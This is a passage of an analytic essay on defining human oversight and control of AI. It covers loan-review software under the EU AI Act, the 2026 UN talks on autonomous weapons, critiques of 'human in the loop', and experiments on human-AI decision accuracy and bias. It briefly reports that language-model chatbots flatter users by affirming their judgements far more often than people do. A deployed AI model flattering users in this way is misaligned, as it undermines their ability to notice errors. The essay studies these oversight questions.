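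### One person or a workplace

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) objects to treating oversight as an individual skill. Banks draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields as different as radiology, policing and law arises from networks of people working together. If so, the ability to oversee an AI system depends on the overseer's relationships with colleagues, the system's developers and the people her decisions affect.

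Banks expects AI to damage the first of these. A precise-looking risk score may discourage a professional from asking a colleague, and flattering chatbots may make her less tolerant of criticism. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did. This is only indirect evidence about a loan reviewer, whose software gives her a score and doesn't flatter her, but the general point is plausible. An employee with nobody to ask will probably miss errors that two people would have found together.

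The law also divides responsibility between providers and deployers, though their work is connected. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that the provider must enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias appears in the deployer's workplace, and both the design and the setting contribute to it. When a reviewer does badly in a test, the fault may lie with whoever designed her screen or set her quota.

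A results-based definition can accommodate much of this. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure, job design and conflicting roles among the factors that help or hinder an overseer, and Gaube and colleagues allow an organisation to distribute oversight among several people. A tester could therefore assess the whole arrangement by counting the wrongful refusals that reach applicants while the reviewer works at her own desk, under her usual quota and free to consult her usual colleagues. If there are too many, the bank fails the test. Banks also wants oversight to prevent harm more effectively, so the disagreement is mostly about what produces good oversight. But if Banks is right, a regulator can't certify someone once and assume she will oversee competently wherever she works.

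Counting wrongful refusals still leaves out part of the reviewer's relationship with applicants. According to Leiden University, Fink thinks that people are not very good at checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs but can give those affected the hearing they are entitled to. Sterz and colleagues say one could define effectiveness by other objectives, and they see no inherent conflict between those and their own. At a busy bank, the objectives at least compete for time. If the reviewer spends ten minutes listening to one applicant, she has no time for twenty other files, and a test that counts only wrong decisions may record the conversation as a loss.

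## The case for leaving the words open

A regulator who tests overseers only by counting wrong decisions has decided that catching errors matters more than giving applicants a hearing. Some lawyers and diplomats would rather postpone such choices. They put words into a law or treaty before anyone has agreed exactly what they require, and expect people to work out the meaning as cases arise. Diplomats have been trying this with "meaningful human control" for more than a decade.

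### A phrase to negotiate over

Richard Moyes, who heads Article 36, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, when he called for such control "over individual attacks". The operator had to have adequate information about the context and take a positive action, and the people who planned and carried out the attack had to be accountable for it. Heather Roff, a researcher who later worked with him, tells this history in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*. She reports that Article 36 then said little about what such control required or how it related to existing law. She writes that Moyes privately called meaningful human control a "political concept" for getting governments to discuss a ban.

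That is her recollection of private remarks, but the two were nearly as frank in a paper they wrote for diplomats meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) starts from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and someone who presses "fire" because a computer indicates a target, without understanding what is happening, doesn't have control in any substantive sense. They call everything between these two cases "a space for discussion and negotiation". In their view, the word "meaningful" mainly signals that governments still have to define the control they want.

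They did suggest what the definition might contain:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the context;
- timely human action, and the potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

These elements leave a lot open. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and in a very fast system another machine may intervene instead of a human. Roff and Moyes are stricter about attacks. They say a weapon may not go from one attack to the next without a human order, and a human must make a legal judgement about each attack. But they admit that nobody has settled how long a single attack can last or how far apart its targets can be. A government could therefore accept their rule and evade much of it by calling a week of strikes across a province one attack.

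The United States prefers a different phrase. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the January 2023 revision kept those words. In a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, the US delegation explained that "appropriate" is flexible because no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation.

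Roff thinks the US phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "meaningful human control" mean essentially the same thing. Under US military doctrine, the duties to spare civilians bind people, not weapons, and neither phrase requires anyone to have physical control of a weapon after launch. If she is right, the choice between the phrases is only about wording. But two governments could both accept her argument and still disagree about whether a weapon may begin a second attack without a new order. Roff and Moyes say it may not, while the US phrase doesn't settle the question.

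### Why a law might use a vague word

Leaving a word open can be more than a negotiating tactic, because lawmakers cannot foresee every case. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that general words have an "open texture". A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Its drafters probably never thought about toy cars, so they never decided whether quiet in the park matters more than the children's fun. In Hart's view, lawmakers who try to settle every application in advance prejudge cases they know nothing about.

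If legislators thinking of loan software had defined human oversight as approving each output, they would have accidentally set the same rule for AI agents. A research leader who sets limits for her agent and reviews its work weekly would fail that definition, even if she caught problems that nobody could see in a single output.

Hart's argument shows why some vagueness is unavoidable. In *The Value of Vagueness*, Timothy Endicott argues that vagueness can also be better than precision, because a precise rule may be arbitrary. Suppose a bank's reviewers must spend at least two minutes on each file. A reviewer who finds and corrects an obvious mistake in thirty seconds breaks the rule, while one who stares blankly at a complicated file for two minutes complies. A duty to review files "properly" treats both more sensibly, although it leaves some cases unclear.

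Jeremy Waldron argues in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* that a vague law can guide people by making them think, even if it doesn't tell them exactly what to do. A driver who must go at a "reasonable" speed has to consider the traffic, the weather and the road, rather than only checking the speedometer against a fixed limit. Similarly, the duty to "duly monitor" a system could lead a conscientious overseer to ask what could go wrong and how she would notice. But a firm that wants to comply as cheaply as possible can use the same words to justify doing very little.

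Lawyers call a fixed speed limit a rule and "reasonable speed" a standard. *Rules versus Standards* (1992), by the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow, argues that rules take more effort to write, because lawmakers have to work out in advance what people should do. Standards take more effort to apply, because everyone who has to follow or enforce them must work it out again. Rules are therefore more worthwhile when similar cases come up often. Banks make thousands of similar loan decisions every day, so it makes sense for a regulator to study them once and set a figure. A new kind of weapon in an unfamiliar setting is a better candidate for a standard.

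### Vagueness and double meanings

These arguments support vagueness but not ambiguity, which lets each side read its own meaning into a word.

People who share a vague idea of control will agree about the clear cases. They will agree that a commander has control if she understands her weapon and can stop it, and that nobody has control over a drone that escapes and picks its own targets. They may argue about a commander who has three seconds to cancel a strike. But suppose one government uses "control" to mean that someone can affect the weapon while it operates, and another uses it to mean that someone set its limits beforehand. They will disagree about a weapon that follows careful limits but that nobody can recall. Each will think the answer is clear, but they will give opposite answers because they have agreed to different things, not because the case is difficult and needs a judge's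 or commander's judgement.

Ambiguity can still help diplomacy by keeping governments talking and letting them cooperate on other points, but it postpones the disagreement without giving anyone a way to resolve it. Vagueness works best when somebody has authority to decide borderline cases. Courts can do this for the AI Act, but in the weapons talks each government mostly interprets the words for itself.

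### What governments agreed on in 2026

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) met formally for thirty days under the CCW to draft, by consensus, elements of an "instrument, without prejudging its nature". The result could therefore become a treaty or a text with no legal force.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Campaigners didn't insist on their own phrase, "meaningful human control". Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) had treated an earlier version of the draft's phrase as equivalent. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) also said that how the text describes the control matters more than what it is called.

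At the last session, which began on 31 August 2026, the governments nevertheless argued at length about the order of the words. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had suggested changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026), Israel welcomed the change because the old order could suggest that people must keep controlling a weapon while it operates. Pakistan objected that if "human" no longer applied to "control", the text might allow a machine to control itself. The United Kingdom supported the new order and said that human control is only one part of a broader set of controls.

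A disagreement about what a commander must be able to do lay behind this. Suppose a commander decides in good faith that a weapon will comply with the law and launches it, but can't do anything if the situation changes. Pakistan thought that such a decision shouldn't be enough by itself. Norway said it would be enough only sometimes, because the law may require the commander to reassess an attack as circumstances change. Israel objected even to the requirement that a human determine the legality of each use, and argued that measures taken beforehand could be enough. These governments would still disagree if they stopped using the words "control" and "judgment".

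Norway's dispute with Singapore, by contrast, was at least partly about what the words meant. Ireland had proposed that people keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore took this to require constant human control, which it considered impossible for an air defence system that has only seconds to react. Norway answered that, on its reading, if the law requires a person to make a judgement at some point, she must be able to act on it then, but she doesn't have to control the weapon the whole time.

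The governments also disagreed about whether to require a list of measures, such as limits on a weapon's targets and on where and how long it operates. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that all of them are necessary, although the details can vary. Israel and Canada treated them as options that depend on the context. Norway called the chair's introduction to the list "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan wanted them to be mandatory but preferred the chair's wording to a text that made them optional. Norway and Pakistan knew that the wording left the question open, so they weren't misled. But a commander who consults the list can't tell from it whether she has to follow it.

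According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 3 September, the chair removed a paragraph because some governments rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Omitting the paragraph was better than using "should", which could have made a legal obligation look like advice.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. Presenting it the following week, the chair said it required "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed its affirmation of "human control and judgment", putting "human" back before "control". The report also restricts systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought.

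However, Human Rights Watch objected that the final version no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. An ICRC working paper (2026) had described these as requirements in the draft report circulated in July, and Roff and Moyes had included most of them in their account of control ten years earlier. The governments thus kept a word for control but dropped much of the text that would have specified what it meant.

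The differences reappeared the following week. According to another United Nations transcript, Russia told a meeting that human control is important but that each state should decide what form it takes. Austria said at the same meeting that humans must always remain in control, and warned against a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Both had joined the consensus, agreeing that the law applies to these weapons and that control matters, but agreeing on the word "control" did not commit them to the same thing.

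The report's description of an autonomous weapon shows that replacing a disputed word with a looser one can also change what a text covers. Earlier drafts described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components, while the final text describes a combination "operating together". The chair said the new words meant the same and avoided a term that delegations might interpret in different ways. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari doubts that the meaning is unchanged. The old wording covered only components that a weapon needs to function, but the new wording might also cover a sensor in a wider network just because it could help identify a target. Governments might then have to review the sensor's legality as if it were part of a weapon.

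By September, 70 of the 128 parties to the CCW supported negotiations on binding rules, but the convention works by consensus. The parties met in November to decide what to do next. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, describes an all-night session that failed to produce a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Governments instead agreed on 21 November "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may have no legal force. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from both the United States and Russia.

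The word "control" hid a disagreement, but everyone knew that "instrument" covered both a treaty and a non-binding text, and that they had not chosen between them.

Some evidence suggests that open wording helped. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* describes an earlier session at which both countries objected to references to human control. In 2026 they joined a consensus on a report that affirms the need for it. But they may have joined only because they found the new wording harmless, since both still opposed a mandate for a binding treaty.

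The US and Chinese presidents also discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". President Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

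Being involved in a decision is different from controlling it. According to Wood, an officer who approves every strike may have little control, and a commander may control a strike she takes no part in through limits she set beforehand. We can conclude from the two governments' statements that both want to be seen to support a human role, but not that they would reject the same weapon.

### A floor under the open words

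Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, had already described this problem in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016). She imagined three states that all endorse the phrase. One requires a human to approve each of a weapon's actions, another requires a human who can veto them, and the third considers the original programming sufficient. Each can truthfully say that it supports meaningful human control, even though their requirements differ.

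Crootof nevertheless saw benefits in imprecision. States are more likely to accept an imprecise standard, and it can adapt to technology that nobody has built yet. She worried most that states might interpret "meaningful human control" in ways that undermine the protections civilians already have. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take feasible precautions. Crootof argued that states should be able to interpret human control as adding to these duties, but never as overriding them.

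Roff gives an example of what can go wrong without such a floor. Some people prefer older weapons because a human pulls the trigger, but she objects that an unguided mortar may do more harm than a more accurate system. If "meaningful human control" required the mortar in such a case, civilians would be less safe. Under Crootof's floor, having a human at the trigger could not excuse an attack carried out without feasible precautions.

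Crootof's floor doesn't settle how much human involvement the law already requires. At the 2026 talks, the ICRC said that existing law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in each specific attack. Israel said that existing law is sufficient and does not require a human determination each time. Both would accept the floor but disagree about what it requires. It is still useful because it rules out the worst readings without requiring agreement on the rest.

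### Filling in the phrase by degrees

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini treat "meaningful human control" as a placeholder and try to specify what it requires. They argue that no single level of control suits all weapons and uses. In their view, though, the people in control must always help to prevent unlawful attacks when the weapon goes wrong, be in a position to be held legally responsible, and ensure that moral agents, rather than machines, make decisions about people's lives.

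To grade control, they use a scale that the computer scientist Noel Sharkey had proposed:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects the target and attacks without human involvement.

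By default, a weapon needs the stricter levels of control. States can allow less only through an international agreement that lists the exceptions, and only if they are satisfied that people can still do all three jobs. A system that shoots down incoming missiles at sea would be an obvious candidate for an exception.

This keeps most of the benefits of an open standard. States can add exceptions as they learn more, and the strict default applies to a weapon that nobody foresaw until states make an exception for it. The default also puts the burden on the government that wants less control, whereas under "appropriate levels of human judgment" it can decide for itself what is appropriate.

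The scale has the same weakness as any definition based on a person's place in the process. An officer at level 3 with five seconds per target may approve everything, so states would also need to specify how much time and information she gets. The exceptions also require international agreement, which is hard to reach because the CCW works by consensus. But a single country can apply the scale when it reviews its own weapons, without waiting for the others.

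### When to stop leaving the words open

Time alone is a poor guide to when governments should define a term, and it is more useful to ask what they are waiting to find out. Roff saw little clarity come out of ten years of debate about meaningful human control, and the 2026 report's drafters still could not agree on what a commander must be able to do after launch.

Leaving a word open is sensible if states are waiting to see how a new kind of system behaves, as long as somebody will review it when the evidence comes in. But in 2026 Israel, Norway and Pakistan could state their disagreement about the commander quite precisely. More experience might change their minds about which rule is best, but it won't settle which one they have agreed to. They need to choose a rule or record in the text that they have not chosen one.

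Lawmakers should also define a term sooner when people have to act on it before anyone with authority can interpret it. If a court finds that a bank's reviews were inadequate, the bank can reconsider the applications it refused. But a ruling on what "control" means can't bring back the victims of an unlawful strike, and an engineer can't add a way to recall a weapon already in the air. Where harm is irreversible, a strict default is better than an open standard, even if it prohibits some uses that would have been safe.

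Loan decisions allow more room for mistakes, but they are so numerous and similar that regulators can soon learn enough to write a rule. Before the AI Act's duties begin in December 2027, regulators could tell banks what share of planted errors a loan reviewer has to catch, while leaving "human oversight" open for AI agents that nobody has built yet.

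## The case for giving the words up

A regulator can set the share of planted errors that a bank's loan reviewer must catch without using the term "human oversight". Some critics want regulators to write rules this way routinely. They think people find the usual terms reassuring but learn nothing from them, and they want at least some of the terms dropped. The case is easiest to make against "human in the loop".

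### A loop with no way back

In *Humanwashing*, Ben Wilson and three colleagues return to an early diagram by Thomas Sheridan, one of the engineers behind the ten-level scale. In the diagram, an operator who receives readings from a machine's sensors and sends instructions back to its motors is literally in the loop.

Wilson and colleagues argue that decision systems usually have no such return path. A bank's software takes data from a form, a payslip and a credit agency, and sends its refusal to the applicant, not back to any of those sources.

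They also think the phrase blurs the difference between being informed and being in charge. A colleague who keeps you "in the loop" tells you what is going on and doesn't normally expect you to do anything, whereas a person in a control loop is there to act. A bank that copies an employee into every refusal could say she is in the loop, and customers would assume she can change the outcome.

Even an accurate use of "human in the loop" leaves out a lot. Suppose two reviewers must each approve every refusal, but one writes down her own decision before she sees the software's, and the other sees the software's first. Both are in the loop in the strict sense, though only the first forms a view that the software hasn't influenced.

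The claim about missing loops is right for a single loan refusal but too broad for AI agents. A coding agent changes a program, tests it and uses the results to decide what to do next. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of such loops and found human approval in 36% of them, mostly for actions that were destructive, involved money or affected live or outside systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats decision-making as part of a control loop. It supports keeping "human-in-the-loop" for safety-critical uses if the person has suitable knowledge, training and support.

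Firms can use "human in the loop" to claim a protection without describing it. That is a more serious complaint than the metaphor's inaccuracy, since an inaccurate metaphor can be harmless, as "sunset" is.

### Humanwashing and its other meanings

Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. Companies and commentators mention a human to show a system in the best light, and leave out the uncomfortable facts. Anyone who meets the phrase "human in the loop" should ask:

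- Does the human help to train the system, or take part in its decisions?
- If she takes part in decisions, what effect does she have, or supposedly have?
- Is there any evidence of that effect?

They conclude that the phrase is probably humanwashing if she has no evident effect. The second bank would do badly on the last question, since the audit found that its reviewer introduced more errors than she corrected. But even a good reviewer has no visible effect while her software makes no mistakes, so the conclusion needs some care.

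"Humanwashing" is itself ambiguous. Scorici, Schultz and Seele (2022) had already used it in *Anthropomorphization and beyond* to mean presenting machines as humanlike in ways that mislead people about what the machines can do. GZERO Media's *What is "human-washing"?* applies it to AI that pretends to be human. Someone who reads that a bank is humanwashing could reasonably think its chatbot claims to be a person.

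### Green's survey

Ben Green objects to the policies behind the words. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 documents from around the world. They included laws and bills, official guidance, and manuals and court rulings on risk-scoring tools that US courts and one county's child welfare service use. He sorted them by the main principle each laid down for the human's role:

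- Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.
- Fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion.
- Seven required human involvement to be "meaningful", and none of these gave a precise definition.

Green found the documents through searches and reading, and deliberately included two controversial kinds of tool, so his counts don't show how common each approach is worldwide. But he found that all three approaches rest on the same untested assumption, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He argues that most of the research contradicts it.

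If he is right, these policies can do harm. Officials and the public accept flawed systems because a human is supposed to check them, and front-line staff take the blame when the check fails. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators, although he had put the system's error rate at 96%.

Green finds the same false comfort in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, *State v. Loomis*. The court let judges consider COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to be arrested again, when deciding parts of a sentence, as long as they used their own discretion and didn't let the score determine the result. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because the score can improve sentencing only if it changes some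 sentences.

Whether the court's rule is contradictory depends partly on what "determine" means. If it means being the only basis for a sentence, the rule is consistent, because a score could decide a close case alongside other factors. But then the rule gives defendants little protection, since someone could still go to prison for longer because of the score.

Green proposes that agencies justify a system before they rely on a human to check it. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, even if people supervised them well. For other high-stakes uses, an agency would have to show how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the agency wants people and software to decide together, it would have to test whether that improves decisions, ideally with laypeople first and then with the staff who do the job. The public or an elected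 body would then approve or reject the agency's report. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

This would stop an agency from using a human signature to excuse bad software. It could also delay good software, because Green's default in doubtful cases is to let people decide alone, even if they turn out to make more mistakes than the software would have.

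Under Green's proposal, a law would require evidence that people improve the decisions instead of just requiring their involvement. He doesn't want simply to remove human oversight, and he even calls his alternative "institutional oversight".

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, limit their criticism to general-purpose AI, such as the language models behind chatbots. An officer can compare a face-matching program's result with the photographs. But a language model's summary of a witness statement can mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence is true. To be sure of catching the omission, the officer would have to read the whole statement, which the summary was meant to avoid. Relins and Birks want police to stop using such models in operations until there is adequate evidence about them. If they are right, a single rule requiring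 "a human in the loop" can't work for both kinds of system.

### Abandoning a concept

Conceptual engineers usually try to give a word a better meaning, but Cappelen (2023), in *The Concept of Democracy*, defends the option of abandoning it. One of his examples is Oscar Wilde, who was asked in court whether a story was blasphemous. Wilde called it disgusting and horrible but said "blasphemous" was not a word of his.

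Cappelen gives four reasons for abandoning a word, and together they make what he calls the perfect argument:

- The word picks out something other than what its users, on reflection, want to talk about.
- It causes a lot of verbal disputes.
- Using it has bad effects.
- People can say what they want to say better without it.

"Human in the loop" does badly on the first three. To test for the first, Cappelen would tell people what the term covers and ask whether that is what they want to talk about. Bank customers who learned that the reviewer has thirty seconds per file would probably say no. The compliance officer and the lawyer have a verbal dispute, and Green describes the bad effects.

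Cappelen also thinks a history of failed and incompatible attempts to improve a word's meaning is a reason to drop it. "Meaningful human control" is beginning to have such a history. People can give up a word and still continue the inquiry. Doctors no longer explain illness by the balance of four bodily fluids, or humours, but they still ask why people get ill. A regulator who dropped "human in the loop" could still ask who would stop a wrongful refusal.

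Other philosophers are more cautious. Kazankov argues that when a word doesn't pick out what people want to talk about, abandoning it is justified only under fairly demanding conditions, and would keep "democracy". The case against "human oversight" is also weaker than Cappelen's case against "democracy". Cappelen suspects that "democracy" has no meaning at all, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act at least lists what an overseer must be able to do, and courts can build on that.

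### A duty without the disputed words

Cappelen points out that Chalmers's method of elimination is a form of abandonment, since people who have managed without a word may as well carry on without it. Lawmakers could use the method as a drafting rule, writing each duty without "oversight", "control", "loop" or "meaningful" and checking whether they still agree on it.

According to Green, Washington State lets public agencies use facial recognition only if high-impact decisions are "subject to meaningful human review". Suppose a legislator borrows those words for automated loan refusals. The policies in Green's survey suggest that a meaningful review needs someone who can overrule the system, understands it and considers all the relevant information. That still leaves a bank plenty of room to argue. A direct version might read as follows, with figures that are only examples:

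- Time: a reviewer handles at most 40 files a day and decides how long to spend on each.
- Information: she reads the application and its supporting documents, and records her own decision before she sees the software's. She then sees the main reasons for its recommendation and a list of its known faults.
- Authority: she can approve a loan without anyone's permission. If she finds a repeated fault, she can hold back all the refusals it affects until a named manager has investigated. The bank may not tie her pay to how many files she finishes or how often she agrees with the software.
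- Errors: twice a year, an outside tester plants 100 wrongful refusals and 100 correct ones among the ordinary files. The reviewers as a group must reverse at least 90 of the wrongful refusals and no more than five of the correct ones. If they fail, the bank stops using the software for refusals until they pass.

A bank with 400 files a day would need ten reviewers. To keep errors at four in 100, the tester has to spread the 100 wrongful refusals over 2,500 files. Ten reviewers can finish these in just over six days, while one would need more than twelve weeks. Testing the group is therefore practical, though a good average could hide one careless reviewer.

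The compliance officer might object that ten reviewers cost too much, and the lawyer might object that one missed error in ten is too many. These are disagreements about money and harm, and neither person could win by redefining "review". Mitchell and colleagues, who want to repair human oversight rather than give it up, could support such a list too. They would probably add regular practice without the software, since they worry that overseers lose their skills. Green would want the bank to justify using the software before adopting it.

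### What a list leaves out

A bank could obey everything on the list and never let an applicant explain a missed payment. A court might still find that bank at fault under a general duty of "meaningful human review". The general words also give the public something to demand. Campaigners got governments to discuss autonomous weapons by calling for "meaningful human control", and a list of technical limits would probably have attracted less support.

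Cappelen considers a similar defence of "democracy", that the word can rally people to good causes. He replies that opponents will exploit it for their own causes, until both sides are shouting empty slogans. Banks can use "human in the loop" as easily as their critics can. But his reply doesn't help a court faced with an evasion that the list's drafters never thought of. To help courts in such cases, legislators could state at the top of the law that its purpose is to prevent wrongful refusals and give applicants a hearing, and tell courts to interpret the list according to that purpose.

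Replacement phrases can become slogans too. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed "computers in the loop", to put people back at the centre. Wilson and colleagues object that this keeps the misleading image of a loop and still hides how the people and machines work together. *Metis AI* prefers "human-in-the-lead", and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses "over the loop" for people who set objectives and review overall results. A firm could adopt any of these phrases without changing what it does. A limit of 40 files a day is harder to adopt without real change, although a bank could still get around tests that use planted errors by training its reviewers to spot only the kinds that testers usually plant.

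The old phrase is also well established. Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost universally that "human-in-the-loop" is the current default, and many expected a move to "human-on-the-loop". One interviewee wanted people in the loop at the start and less involved as confidence in the system grew. For engineers like this one, the two phrases mark a useful distinction. Yet the same study says that a national law requiring human responsibility for lethal autonomous decisions rules out having a human on the loop. This doesn't follow unless the law says more, because a commander can be responsible for a strike she could have stopped but didn't have to approve.

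People also cannot opt out of legal terms that are already in force. A bank that stops saying "human oversight" will still have to comply with Article 14 when it starts to apply, and a court will have to decide what the article requires. But as Cappelen allows, people who have given up a word can still quote it. A compliance officer can cite "human oversight" as the name of the legal duty and then describe in other words what the reviewer does.

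"In the loop" is easier to drop, because it doesn't appear in Article 14 of the AI Act or Article 22 of the GDPR. The second bank could replace it in its terms and conditions with: "Before we refuse you a loan, an employee reads your whole application and can approve it herself." The bank could not truthfully say this while its employees have only thirty seconds for each file.

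## Which definitions go with fewer errors and less harm

Even if an employee reads every application before a bank can refuse it, her review can make the bank's decisions worse. The definitions of oversight and control differ in how far they rule this out. For the review of single decisions, a short calculation shows what a reviewer must achieve to reduce errors.

### When review adds errors

Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer then looks at every case. She corrects 10% of the errors, which is five, and wrongly reverses 2% of the 950 correct decisions, which is 19. The number of errors rises from 50 to 64. She adds more errors than she corrects, despite the lower percentage, because there are 19 times as many correct decisions as errors.

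In general, review lowers the number of errors only if:

*error rate × share of errors caught > share of sound outputs × rate of wrong reversals*

In the example, the left side is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 and the right side is 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019. If she kept reversing 2% of the sound outputs, she would have to catch 38% of the errors to offset the ones she introduced. Now suppose the provider improves the software so that it errs in only ten cases out of 1,000. She would introduce about 20 errors, so even catching all ten would not be enough. A review that reduced errors with last year's software can therefore add errors with this year's, even if the reviewer works exactly as before.

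The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If each error she corrects would have done more than 3.8 times (19 divided by five) as much harm as each one she introduces, she reduces the total harm even though she increases the number of errors. That could easily be true of a doctor who checks radiation doses, if missing an overdose injures a patient and wrongly reversing a dose only delays treatment.

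It also matters which cases she sees. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studied lending, considers human judgement indispensable, particularly in ambiguous credit cases. Suppose 30 of the 50 errors fall among 100 doubtful cases, and the reviewer sees only those. At the same rates as before, she corrects three errors and introduces one or two, so her review now lowers the total slightly, to about 48. This works only if the software can pick out the doubtful cases, and it may give some of its worst mistakes its highest confidence scores.

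The condition doesn't depend on whether a decision can go out without the reviewer. A firm can satisfy the strict definition of a human in the loop however few errors its reviewer catches and however many correct decisions she reverses. Definitions based on results do better, but only if they count both the errors caught and the correct decisions reversed. A reviewer who had to catch nine in ten wrongful refusals, with no limit on wrong reversals, could pass by approving nearly everyone.

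### People who have the last word

Experiments suggest that the reviewer in the example is not unusual. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict whether defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they couldn't judge its accuracy or their own. Walter (2023), a policy brief on the AI Act, cites a 2022 online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants failed to spot and improve incorrect recommendations. An article in The Parliament Magazine describes another experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

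The same article also gives examples of success, in which people took over from autonomous cars that were getting into danger and child welfare experts corrected an algorithm's bad advice. Results vary with the task, so single experiments prove little either way.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which researchers usually call a small effect. The combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

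*AutoAnalysis* (2026) extends this work with software that adds new studies as they appear. Its most recent run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with an AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in experiments that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse, by 0.35 standard deviations, than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. That shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown.

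Both findings can be true, and a firm can cite whichever it likes. A firm that says "Our staff decide better with AI" is comparing the combination with people alone. A regulator who requires oversight wants to know whether the system does less harm with an overseer than without one, which means comparing the combination with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues partly answer that question. Where people were better judges than the AI, the combination beat the people and therefore the AI too, but where the AI was better, it did better alone than in the combination.

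In experiments like these, people usually see the machine's advice and then make the final choice, so they are in the loop in the strict sense. The results show that an arrangement can meet that definition and still lose accuracy. Comparing the combination with the better of the person and the machine, each working alone, tests for synergy, the most demanding standard that Gaube and colleagues set out. On average, the combinations fail that test. They could still meet the easier standard of error detection, since a person may catch many errors while introducing others.

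*Humanwashing* also notes that in the 2024 analysis, the losses came in tasks where people decide something and the gains in tasks where they create something. Reviewing loans is a decision task. Much of the software in these experiments is weaker than what firms can buy in 2026, so a reviewer today will less often be a better judge than the software.

### Recommendations that discriminate

Under Article 14, overseers are supposed to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment on whether overseers prevent discrimination, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The experiment began with 528 people in Italy and Germany who played applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five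 minutes, and decided how much of a loan to repay when nothing forced them to repay any.

The researchers then trained two types of AI to predict who would do well. The "generic" type used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" type left out gender and nationality, which lowered accuracy from about 91% to 85%. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between 12 pairs of applicants. A third worked without AI, a third used the fair type and a third used the generic type. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed.

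The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI, which discriminated strongly in favour of men, as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. Their bias against men disappeared with the fair AI, but with the generic AI they became biased against women and also disadvantaged Italians.

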